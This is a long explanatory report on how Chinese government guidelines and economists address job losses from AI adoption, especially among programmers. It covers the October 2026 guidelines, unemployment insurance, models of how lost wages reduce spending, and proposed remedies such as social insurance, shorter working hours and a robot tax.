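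Unemployment insurance stays mostly the same. The General Office told officials to pay existing benefits in full and on time. According to Beijing News, workers qualify if they and their employer have paid contributions for at least a year, they lost their job involuntarily, and they have registered as unemployed and are looking for work. Programmers who resign under pressure may have trouble showing that they left involuntarily. Provinces normally set the benefit below the local minimum wage, so it replaces only a small part of a programmer's salary. The insurance fund also pays for recipients' basic medical insurance while the benefit lasts.

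Programmers who turn to delivery or ride-hailing enter what officials call flexible employment, which covers gig, part-time and self-employed work. The General Office encourages people in flexible employment to join the pension scheme for urban employees, but those who join on their own normally pay the whole contribution, including the employer's share. The General Office also wants to extend trial schemes that compensate platform workers for injuries, though not for a lack of orders. Jilin province started one on 1 July 2026 for 25 platforms in ride-hailing, fast delivery and local freight.

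The General Office told officials to regulate AI in personnel work and act against discrimination, fake job advertisements and violations of privacy or the right to rest. This could help programmers whose employers use software to monitor them outside working hours, or who apply for jobs where software screens out applicants over 35. The instructions don't cover ranking staff by token use. In the June plan, the State Council made a more specific promise to gig workers, saying that platforms should let them know about, take part in and choose between the algorithmic rules applied to them.

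### What employers have to do

The October guidelines are administrative guidance, which ranks below laws and regulations. Zhang Ying concludes that they create no new duties for employers and set no penalties. Companies must still obey existing laws on dismissal, insurance and discrimination.

| Measure | Does it bind employers? | Who pays | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer period before AI takes over jobs | No | The employer | Nobody |
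| Notice or a month's pay under Article 40 | Yes, under existing law | The employer | Arbitrators and courts |
| Risk assessment of AI projects | Only through an official review | Not specified | The reviewing authority |
| Retraining | No general duty to retrain a displaced worker | Mostly employers, with state subsidies | Local officials, for subsidised courses |
| Unemployment insurance | Yes, they must contribute | The insurance fund | Social insurance and labour authorities |
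| Ban on discrimination and on violations of privacy or rest | Yes, under existing law | The employer | Labour inspectors, other regulators and courts |
| Employee pension for flexible workers | No | Mostly the worker | Nobody, because joining is voluntary |

The guidelines include no budget. In the June plan, the State Council expects companies to provide most training, with subsidised courses as a supplement. It wants employers to set aside the money for staff education that existing rules require, and local governments to use employment subsidies and the unemployment insurance fund. This arrangement favours people who still have jobs, because a company has very little reason to train programmers it is about to dismiss.

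Labour departments and the planning authorities share responsibility for carrying out the October guidelines, so the National Development and Reform Commission has to limit the effects of the AI adoption it also promotes.

Guidance can still change what companies do, because officials can take it into account when they distribute money or review projects, and judges may refer to it when deciding whether an employer behaved reasonably. Zhang Ying expects ministries and local governments to write detailed rules within one or two years. That may be optimistic, since the rules for labelling AI content took about four years to become precise. Zhang advises companies to start keeping records of how AI projects affect jobs and what retraining they offer.

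### The official case for AI and employment

The government expects AI to create jobs as well as destroy them, as earlier technologies did by encouraging investment and spending. In January 2026 邱超奕 accepted that AI may take over standardised and entry-level work, but argued that it also pushes the labour market towards better jobs. The state should therefore train people, protect their basic living standards and help them through the change. On this view, slowing AI everywhere would sacrifice the growth that pays for new jobs. Caution makes sense mainly where many people with few other skills could lose work at once.

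Officials and scholars close to the government accept that AI can hurt workers. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) quotes Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, on the "Engels' pause", a period in Britain's industrial revolution when output rose but workers' wages hardly did. Wang considers such pauses temporary and blames the way people organise production around a technology rather than the technology itself. On this view, the remedy is to share the gains more widely. Cai Fang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the institutions in place before workers feel the impact. He favours developing services in which productivity is low and demand rises strongly as prices fall, because these can take on more workers.

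Britain's temporary pause lasted for decades. A 40-year-old programmer can't wait that long, and a buffer of a few months is designed for a much shorter gap between jobs. The government's case is strongest if new work appears quickly and suits the people who lost the old work, but neither is certain.

Wei Qijia, a researcher at a centre under the planning commission, suggested going further than the guidelines by regulating unnecessary job displacement that brings no matching benefit to society. An example might be a company that saves wages but wastes its customers' time by replacing its helpline with a chatbot that can't solve problems. Programming would be harder to judge, because the same coding agent can produce useful new software at one company and only reduce the wage bill at another.

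### The promised jobs

The General Office named AI engineers, AI trainers and digital management specialists among the occupations it wants to expand. It set no target for their number and did not indicate their pay. It also wants the eastern provinces to develop the core of the AI industry, and the central and western regions to take on data labelling and the manufacture of smart devices. Data labellers mark up text, images or other material so that an AI model can learn from it. For a programmer laid off in Beijing or Hangzhou, taking a data labelling job could mean moving inland as well as changing occupation.

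Xinhua reports that new AI-related job advertisements on the recruitment platform Maimai rose 789% year on year in the first seven months of 2026. Xinhua gives no totals, and companies may have begun to mention AI in advertisements for jobs that already existed. Zhaopin's figures for the first quarter show a much smaller rise of 17% for AI trainers and similar basic data jobs.

China had about 6,200 AI companies in 2025. If each hired 100 more people, they would create 620,000 jobs, enough for about 5% of the graduates of 2026. Companies in other industries will hire AI staff too, but laid-off workers would have to compete with those graduates for the openings.

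In June JD.com announced that it would send 700,000 delivery and other manual workers to more than 120 vocational schools to learn to maintain and repair robots. Zhang Ying writes that robot maintenance is expected to provide only about 10,000 jobs, or one for every 70 people trained. Other employers might hire some of the rest. Few companies could afford to retrain people on this scale.

Some people who trained as data annotators or AI trainers have complained on social media about low pay, repetitive tasks and few chances of promotion, according to Farquharson. Others said that employers didn't value their training certificates. People with bad experiences are more likely to post about them, so these complaints don't show what is typical. But they fit the pattern in AI drama production, where jobs that were quick to learn were also insecure.

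The title of AI trainer also covers very different kinds of work. Yuchen's job depends on years of experience with customers, which a new graduate can't quickly gain. Someone who labels thousands of similar images has much less bargaining power.

These jobs may not last either. Zhou, who won the Hangzhou case, had a job similar to an AI trainer's and lost it when language models began doing the checking that the job involved.

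AI engineering suits most programmers' skills better than labelling does, and it probably pays much more. But an experienced web developer may need months of study to qualify, and the October guidelines don't guarantee an income for that long.

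## What economists expected in late 2026

Most Chinese economists who wrote about AI and employment in 2026 expected AI to eliminate jobs and lower incomes in the near term, but they disagreed about the long term. This finding comes from Farquharson's 27 October preview of a survey by the newsletter Sinification and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The survey reviews scholars' public arguments and isn't a poll, so its "near unanimity" about the near term covers only people who chose to write about the subject, and those who see little danger have less reason to write.

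Economists who agree that AI will do harm may still disagree about how much it has done so far. Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, said at a Shanghai finance conference in October that AI's impact on employment was not yet very severe and mostly affected junior office jobs, according to *江小涓谈AI对就业的影响* (2026). A report on a panel at the same conference, *当AI重塑劳动力市场，制度应如何前瞻适配？* (2026), cites an OECD finding that only 1% to 2% of companies using AI had cut staff because of it. The figure is a share of companies, so a few large employers could still have cut many jobs.

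Vincent Chan, a strategist at the investment advisory firm Aletheia Capital, told The Wire China that the weak job market of the previous year or two hardly reflected AI's effect yet. Leah Fahy of Capital Economics blamed the weakness on China's growing dependence on exports, because industry employs fewer people per unit of output than the rest of the economy.

The labour economist Cai Fang expects AI's harm to come before its benefits. He said in October that productivity gains from AI would follow a J-curve, with little or no gain at first and a steep rise later, according to Yicai Global's *AI's Impact on Employment Not Yet Seen in Global Economic Data*. Companies can dismiss people long before learning to use the technology well, as the music platforms did with their song sorters.

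### How lost wages could cost more jobs

Many of the economists in Farquharson's survey fear a spiral that starts when a company with thin profit margins replaces staff with AI. The dismissed workers lose their wages or take worse-paid work, so they spend less. Shops, restaurants and online platforms then sell less and cut pay or jobs in turn. Weak sales also give these businesses a stronger reason to replace their remaining staff with AI.

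Cutting staff makes sense for each company but can hurt all of them if everyone does it, which Cai (2025) calls a fallacy of composition in *从人工智能视角重新认识社会保障*. No single company has a reason to stop, because it can't expect its competitors to do the same and would fall behind.

The size of the effect depends on how much households cut their spending and how much the lost sales reduce wages. In an invented example, households spend 60 yuan less for every 100 yuan of lost wages, and every 100 yuan of lost sales reduces wages by 50 yuan and profits, taxes and imports by a combined 50 yuan.

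| Round | Lost wages (yuan) | Lost household spending (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| All later rounds | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Total | about 143 | about 86 |

If *c* is the share of lost wages that households stop spending and *w* is the share of lost sales that falls on wages, an initial loss of 100 yuan in wages reduces spending by a total of 100*c* / (1 − *cw*). In this example, each round is 30% as large as the one before, so the spiral fades and the total is 86 yuan. The damage would be greater if companies responded to weak sales by automating more. If 80% of lost sales fell on wages, the total would rise to 115 yuan. People who still have jobs may also save more because they fear losing them.

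Layoffs at technology companies are too small to start a national spiral. Even if all 130,000 job cuts that IANS claimed were real and each worker lost a full year's average pay at the sector's non-private employers, household spending would fall by about 28 billion yuan. Alibaba alone invested more than twice that between April and June 2026.

The danger is greater if AI displaces office workers in general. The Wire China reports that, by some estimates, fewer than a quarter of China's 725 million workers have white-collar jobs, and the average office worker earns 93,190 yuan a year. If nine million of them lost their jobs and found no other income, spending would fall by about 720 billion yuan, or roughly 0.5% of China's annual output. That would hurt an economy where demand is already weak, but it would be far from a collapse.

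In *The Paradox of Productivity Reconstruction in the AI Era*, Yao and Liu (2026) discuss a Citrini Research essay written as a memo from 2028 about an economic crisis caused by AI. They call its scenario extreme but internally coherent. A coherent scenario can still rest on unlikely assumptions, such as very fast AI adoption with almost no response from governments.

### What could offset the lost spending

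The table leaves out the 100 yuan that the first company saves on wages. If the company uses 40 yuan of it to lower its prices, and its customers spend 24 yuan of that elsewhere, the first loss to other businesses falls from 60 to 36 yuan, and the total from 86 to about 51.

Lower prices help if they result from lower costs and people can still afford to buy. They can do harm if companies cut prices because people are buying less, since incomes fall while debts stay the same. Chan fears the harmful kind of price cuts. If AI's benefits don't raise wages, he said, China will have "a small group with a lot of capital and a very deflationary economy".

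The company could also invest its savings. If it spends 60 yuan on Chinese-made computing equipment, those sales offset the first 60 yuan of lost consumer sales. But equipment makers may employ fewer people. If only 20% of their sales goes to wages, household spending still falls by about 75 yuan in all, although total sales fall by only about 15. Spending on imported chips helps Chinese workers much less.

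Public spending works faster. If the state gives displaced workers 50 yuan for every 100 yuan of lost wages, the total fall in spending halves to 43 yuan. But the funding proposals in Farquharson's survey rely on value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that consumers largely pay through higher prices, so households would give back some of what they received.

Exports could replace some of the lost demand at home, but other countries may not accept a flood of Chinese goods. Yasheng Huang warns of massive new economic imbalances from the combination of AI and China's dominance in manufacturing (*The China Shock in the AI Era*, 2026).

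### Why AI might create more work

Peng Wensheng, a former head of the research institute at the investment bank CICC, is optimistic about employment in *AI不是泡沫，就业也无大忧* (2026). He argues that machines replace some workers but also need workers to run them. If one person can look after two machines, a factory that goes from two machines to four needs a second person. Lower production costs also raise incomes and spending, so total employment can grow even if each product takes less labour.

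Software could fit this argument well. In the earlier example, coding agents reduced the labour a team needs by 32%. If the price of software falls by the same percentage and customers spend the same total as before, every programmer still has work. If customers spend more in total, companies need more programmers. Higher spending is plausible because many clinics, farms and small factories have never been able to afford software made for them.

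But customers may not need a programmer for the extra software. Yajun Zhang, who runs a consultancy in Hong Kong, told The Wire China that a supplier had quoted $6,000 and three weeks for her website. She subscribed to a $50 AI coding platform instead and made the site and a logo herself in three days. Her website counts as new demand for software, but it gave no programmer any work. The optimistic argument is stronger for complicated systems, where the customer still needs someone to work out what to build and take responsibility for it.

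Peng also links jobs to the question of whether AI investment is a bubble. If AI doesn't replace much labour, there should be no severe unemployment, but investors may never earn back what they have spent. If it replaces a lot, the investment may pay off at the workers' expense. Investors and workers can both do well only if AI also raises growth in other ways. Nobody knows how large that growth would be. At one forum, another speaker predicted AI would add 10 to 20 percentage points to economic growth, ten times the figure Peng had just presented.

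Economists often describe this contest with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Li Lixing and Wang explain in their review. Imagine all the tasks in the economy along a line of length one, from the oldest and simplest to the newest and most complex. Machines do the tasks up to a point *I*, and people do the rest, up to the newest task, *N*. In the simplest version of the model, workers' share of total income is

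*N* − *I*.

Automation raises *I*, which reduces workers' share of income, while new tasks raise *N*, which increases it. If *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.4, workers receive 60% of income. If automation then raises *I* to 0.5 and new tasks raise *N* only to 1.05, their share falls to 55%. Workers can still be better off if total income grows by more than about 9%.

Scarcity also protects workers. When AI makes some tasks very cheap, the tasks that still need people become relatively scarce and expensive, as long as customers can't do without them. A bank that can write code almost for free still needs someone to decide which transactions to block. This protection disappears if AI can do those tasks too. Li Lixing and Wang cite work by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek in which workers' share of income can approach zero once machines become a broad substitute for people.

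Bai, Zhu and Luo (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, add AI's ability to learn by itself to the Acemoglu–Restrepo model and find that this worsens the outlook for employment. In programming, for example, a new task such as supervising agents protects workers only until agents can supervise one another. The result is a warning that depends on how fast the researchers assume AI learns, and it doesn't measure the effect on employment so far.

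### Lessons from earlier changes

Zhang Yansheng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Macroeconomic Research, compared AI with China's entry into the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Many people feared for farming, banking and carmaking at the time, but efficiency improved and employment grew, according to *AI是“抢饭碗”还是“加饭碗”？* (2026). He expects growth in services and other changes in the economy to create new jobs this time too.

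The comparison shows that experts can greatly overestimate a shock. But joining the WTO gave Chinese companies easier access to foreign customers when Chinese labour was cheap, so they had a strong reason to hire. AI does not give them similar access to new customers, and companies can use it instead of workers if it costs less.

Jiang gave the more recent example of film and television, where she said employment fell from 1.3 million to 700,000 as technology took over much of the production work, while micro-dramas created more than a million jobs. Those figures imply a total of at least 1.7 million jobs. However, the industry association counts only about 647,000 jobs in or supported by micro-dramas, which would bring the total to about 1.35 million, barely above the original 1.3 million. Jiang also sees a benefit in ordinary people being able to earn money from a drama with only a few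 thousand viewers, but such earnings may be far too small to live on.

Wages can lag behind productivity for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this the "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels. Wages later caught up, which supports the optimists' view.

Cai fears a similar pause in China if AI harms workers and they don't share its benefits. *The Economic Singularity* (Zhou, 2026) summarises an article in which he cites American research on experienced workers who lost their jobs. Their incomes stayed lower for years, in many industries. A programmer may therefore suffer lasting harm even if the economy recovers quickly.

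### Cai, Wei and Prasad on the long term

In *Theorising AI's impact on China's employment future* (2026), Cai describes two phases of AI's effect on employment. In the first, AI replaces less skilled workers and creates jobs for more skilled ones, so education limits how many of the new jobs workers can fill. In the second, AI matches or surpasses human intelligence and tends to replace all jobs, and being more skilled than one's colleagues no longer helps. Cai already sees the first phase everywhere, along with early signs of the second.

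According to Zhou, Cai estimates job destruction by subtracting China's net increase in urban jobs from its count of new urban jobs. He finds that job creation has been fairly stable for a decade while destruction has grown. He draws the path so far as an L and hopes that good policy will help job creation recover, adding a J to complete a U. His measure includes jobs lost to any cause, such as changes in industry, so it can't show how much of the increase in destruction is due to AI.

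Wei Qijia, of the planning commission's State Information Center, is more optimistic. According to Yicai Global, he wants policymakers to separate the long-term trend from the short-term pain of adjustment, and neither to exaggerate the impact nor to avoid the problem. *中国AI发展决不是“少数人的盛宴”* (2026), a commentary from the state newspaper Economic Daily, accuses some foreign media of treating a short-term adjustment as AI's lasting effect. It argues that China introduces AI gradually and gives workers time to adapt. That description fits robotaxis better than coding agents, which the industry ministry wants software companies to adopt quickly.

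Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell University, expects AI to raise productivity across the economy but fears it will severely disrupt employment. He told Chan and Fu that China's technology industries may be productive without creating many jobs, and that AI could make this problem worse and harm social stability. Shen Yan of Peking University expects repeated small job cuts to become normal, and doubts that highly specialised new jobs can make up for the traditional ones that disappear.

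Wei and Prasad could both be right, because they are writing about different periods. The disagreement is over whether the people who lose jobs can move into the new ones before their savings run out, and whether the second phase arrives before the economy has recovered from the first.

### Whether an ageing country needs fewer jobs

China's shrinking workforce is another reason for optimism. Xuenan Cao, a professor at San Francisco Bay University, told Chan and Fu that by 2050 China would have fewer than two working-age adults for each retired person, compared with more than 2.5 in the United States. Automation could then do work that there were too few people to do. If the workforce shrank by 1% a year, AI could remove almost 10% of all jobs over ten years without raising unemployment.

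Ageing could also leave care homes and factories short of staff while offices still have too many applicants. Many of the people who retire in the coming years have worked in factories, on farms or on building sites, while the millions of new graduates want office jobs. A laid-off programmer could take some of the vacant care and factory jobs, but usually at much lower pay.

Farquharson notes that ageing could encourage automation but also limit how much people can spend on services. AI agents can replace the output of missing workers, but not their spending or pension contributions. The demographic argument works best if the state taxes some of the extra output and passes the revenue on to retired people, who can then spend it.

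### The remedies compared

Economists have proposed several remedies that go beyond the October guidelines or would make them much stronger.

| Remedy | Main cost | How soon it could help | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills accounts | Contributions from workers, employers and the state | Months for a course, years to build up savings | Suitable new jobs may not exist |
| Broader social insurance | Large, permanent public spending | Quickly for cash payments, 10–20 years for full reform | Funding, and Xi Jinping's objection to "welfarism" |
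| Shorter legal working hours | Higher hourly labour costs or lower monthly pay | Soon after a change in the law | Weak enforcement |
| Tax on AI profits | Possibly less investment in AI | Once AI earns large profits | Fear of discouraging companies from upgrading |
| Slower deployment | Lost productivity and competitiveness | At once | Conflict with AI Plus, and office software is hard to supervise |

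A skills account would collect money from workers, employers and the state to pay for training. If each paid in 1% of the worker's salary, someone earning the 2025 average wage at the sector's non-private employers would have about 37,000 yuan after five years. That would pay for a good course but replace less than two months' pay, so it wouldn't support a family through a long period of study.

Social insurance deals with lost income directly. *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Guo and Jia, 2026) translates an article in which Cai calls for living wages in place of minimum wages, an unconditional basic pension for all older people, and wider income support that borrows from universal basic income. According to Scanlon, Cai has also suggested subsidies for work that machines can't make much more productive, such as the performing arts, and for businesses with "nostalgic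 value", such as bookshops.

The cost depends mostly on how many people qualify. Paying one million displaced workers 3,000 yuan a month would cost 36 billion yuan a year. Paying the same to all 280 million gig workers that The Wire China counted would cost about 10 trillion. Cai nevertheless favours broad coverage, because AI makes it harder to identify in advance who will need help. His *人工智能时代的社会保障* (2025) proposes that the state distribute money first to help growth, and rely on productivity gains from AI to balance its budget over time. If those gains come late, the state will have to borrow more or pay less.

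A universal income also conflicts with President Xi Jinping's views. In a 2021 speech he criticised Latin American governments whose generous welfare had, in his view, created a group of lazy people, and in 2022 he wrote that China must avoid the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism", according to Sheehan. Part of his objection is practical, since a government that promises more than it can afford will eventually disappoint people, but Sheehan also sees a stronger ideological dislike of handouts. Cai replies that the fear of supporting idle people belongs to a time when most people who wanted work could find it. Xi might find it easier to accept a temporary benefit for people dismissed because of AI, though officials would have to decide which dismissals AI had really caused.

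Bai, Zhu and Luo want the government to reduce legal working hours in planned steps, so that more people share the remaining work. The team in the example, which needs 32% less labour, could keep everyone by cutting a 40-hour week to about 27 hours. The employer would save nothing on wages if monthly pay stayed the same, while each programmer would lose about a third of their income if pay fell with hours. A shorter legal week would also do little for people on 996 schedules, who already work far beyond the current limit.

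A tax on monopoly profits from AI could pay for some of the other remedies. Some economists in Farquharson's survey discuss such a "robot tax" cautiously, because it could discourage companies from modernising. It might also raise little at first, since the Alibaba division that develops AI models was still making large losses in 2026. Jiang suggests changing existing taxes instead. Companies can reclaim VAT on equipment but get no similarly stable reward for employing people, so the tax system favours machines. A tax break for employers would be simpler to introduce, though it would also reward many companies for keeping staff they never planned to dismiss.

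Slower deployment helps workers soonest, but it could sacrifice some of AI's productivity gains. A company that kept 100 programmers on 30,000 yuan a month each when it needed only 68 would spend about 11.5 million yuan a year on wages for the other 32, and a competitor without that cost could charge less. Jeffrey Wilson, a labour lawyer in Shanghai, asked in The Wire China how the country could protect employees and also make its companies "very, very competitive". Scanlon argues that concern for stable employment may make China less able to spread disruptive AI than many assume.

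The loss is smaller if the company finds useful work for those 32 people. Cai (2025), in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, argues that reducing labour is not the only way to raise productivity, and wants policy to favour AI that helps people do more. A company with plenty of unfinished projects can follow this advice at little cost, but one whose market has stopped growing would mostly be paying people who have too little to do.

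Sheehan thinks officials see obstacles to layoffs as a way to buy time. One economist in Farquharson's survey warns that social security reforms could take 10 to 20 years, by which time falling prices and weak demand could be entrenched. Courts and cautious officials are unlikely to hold office software back for nearly that long.
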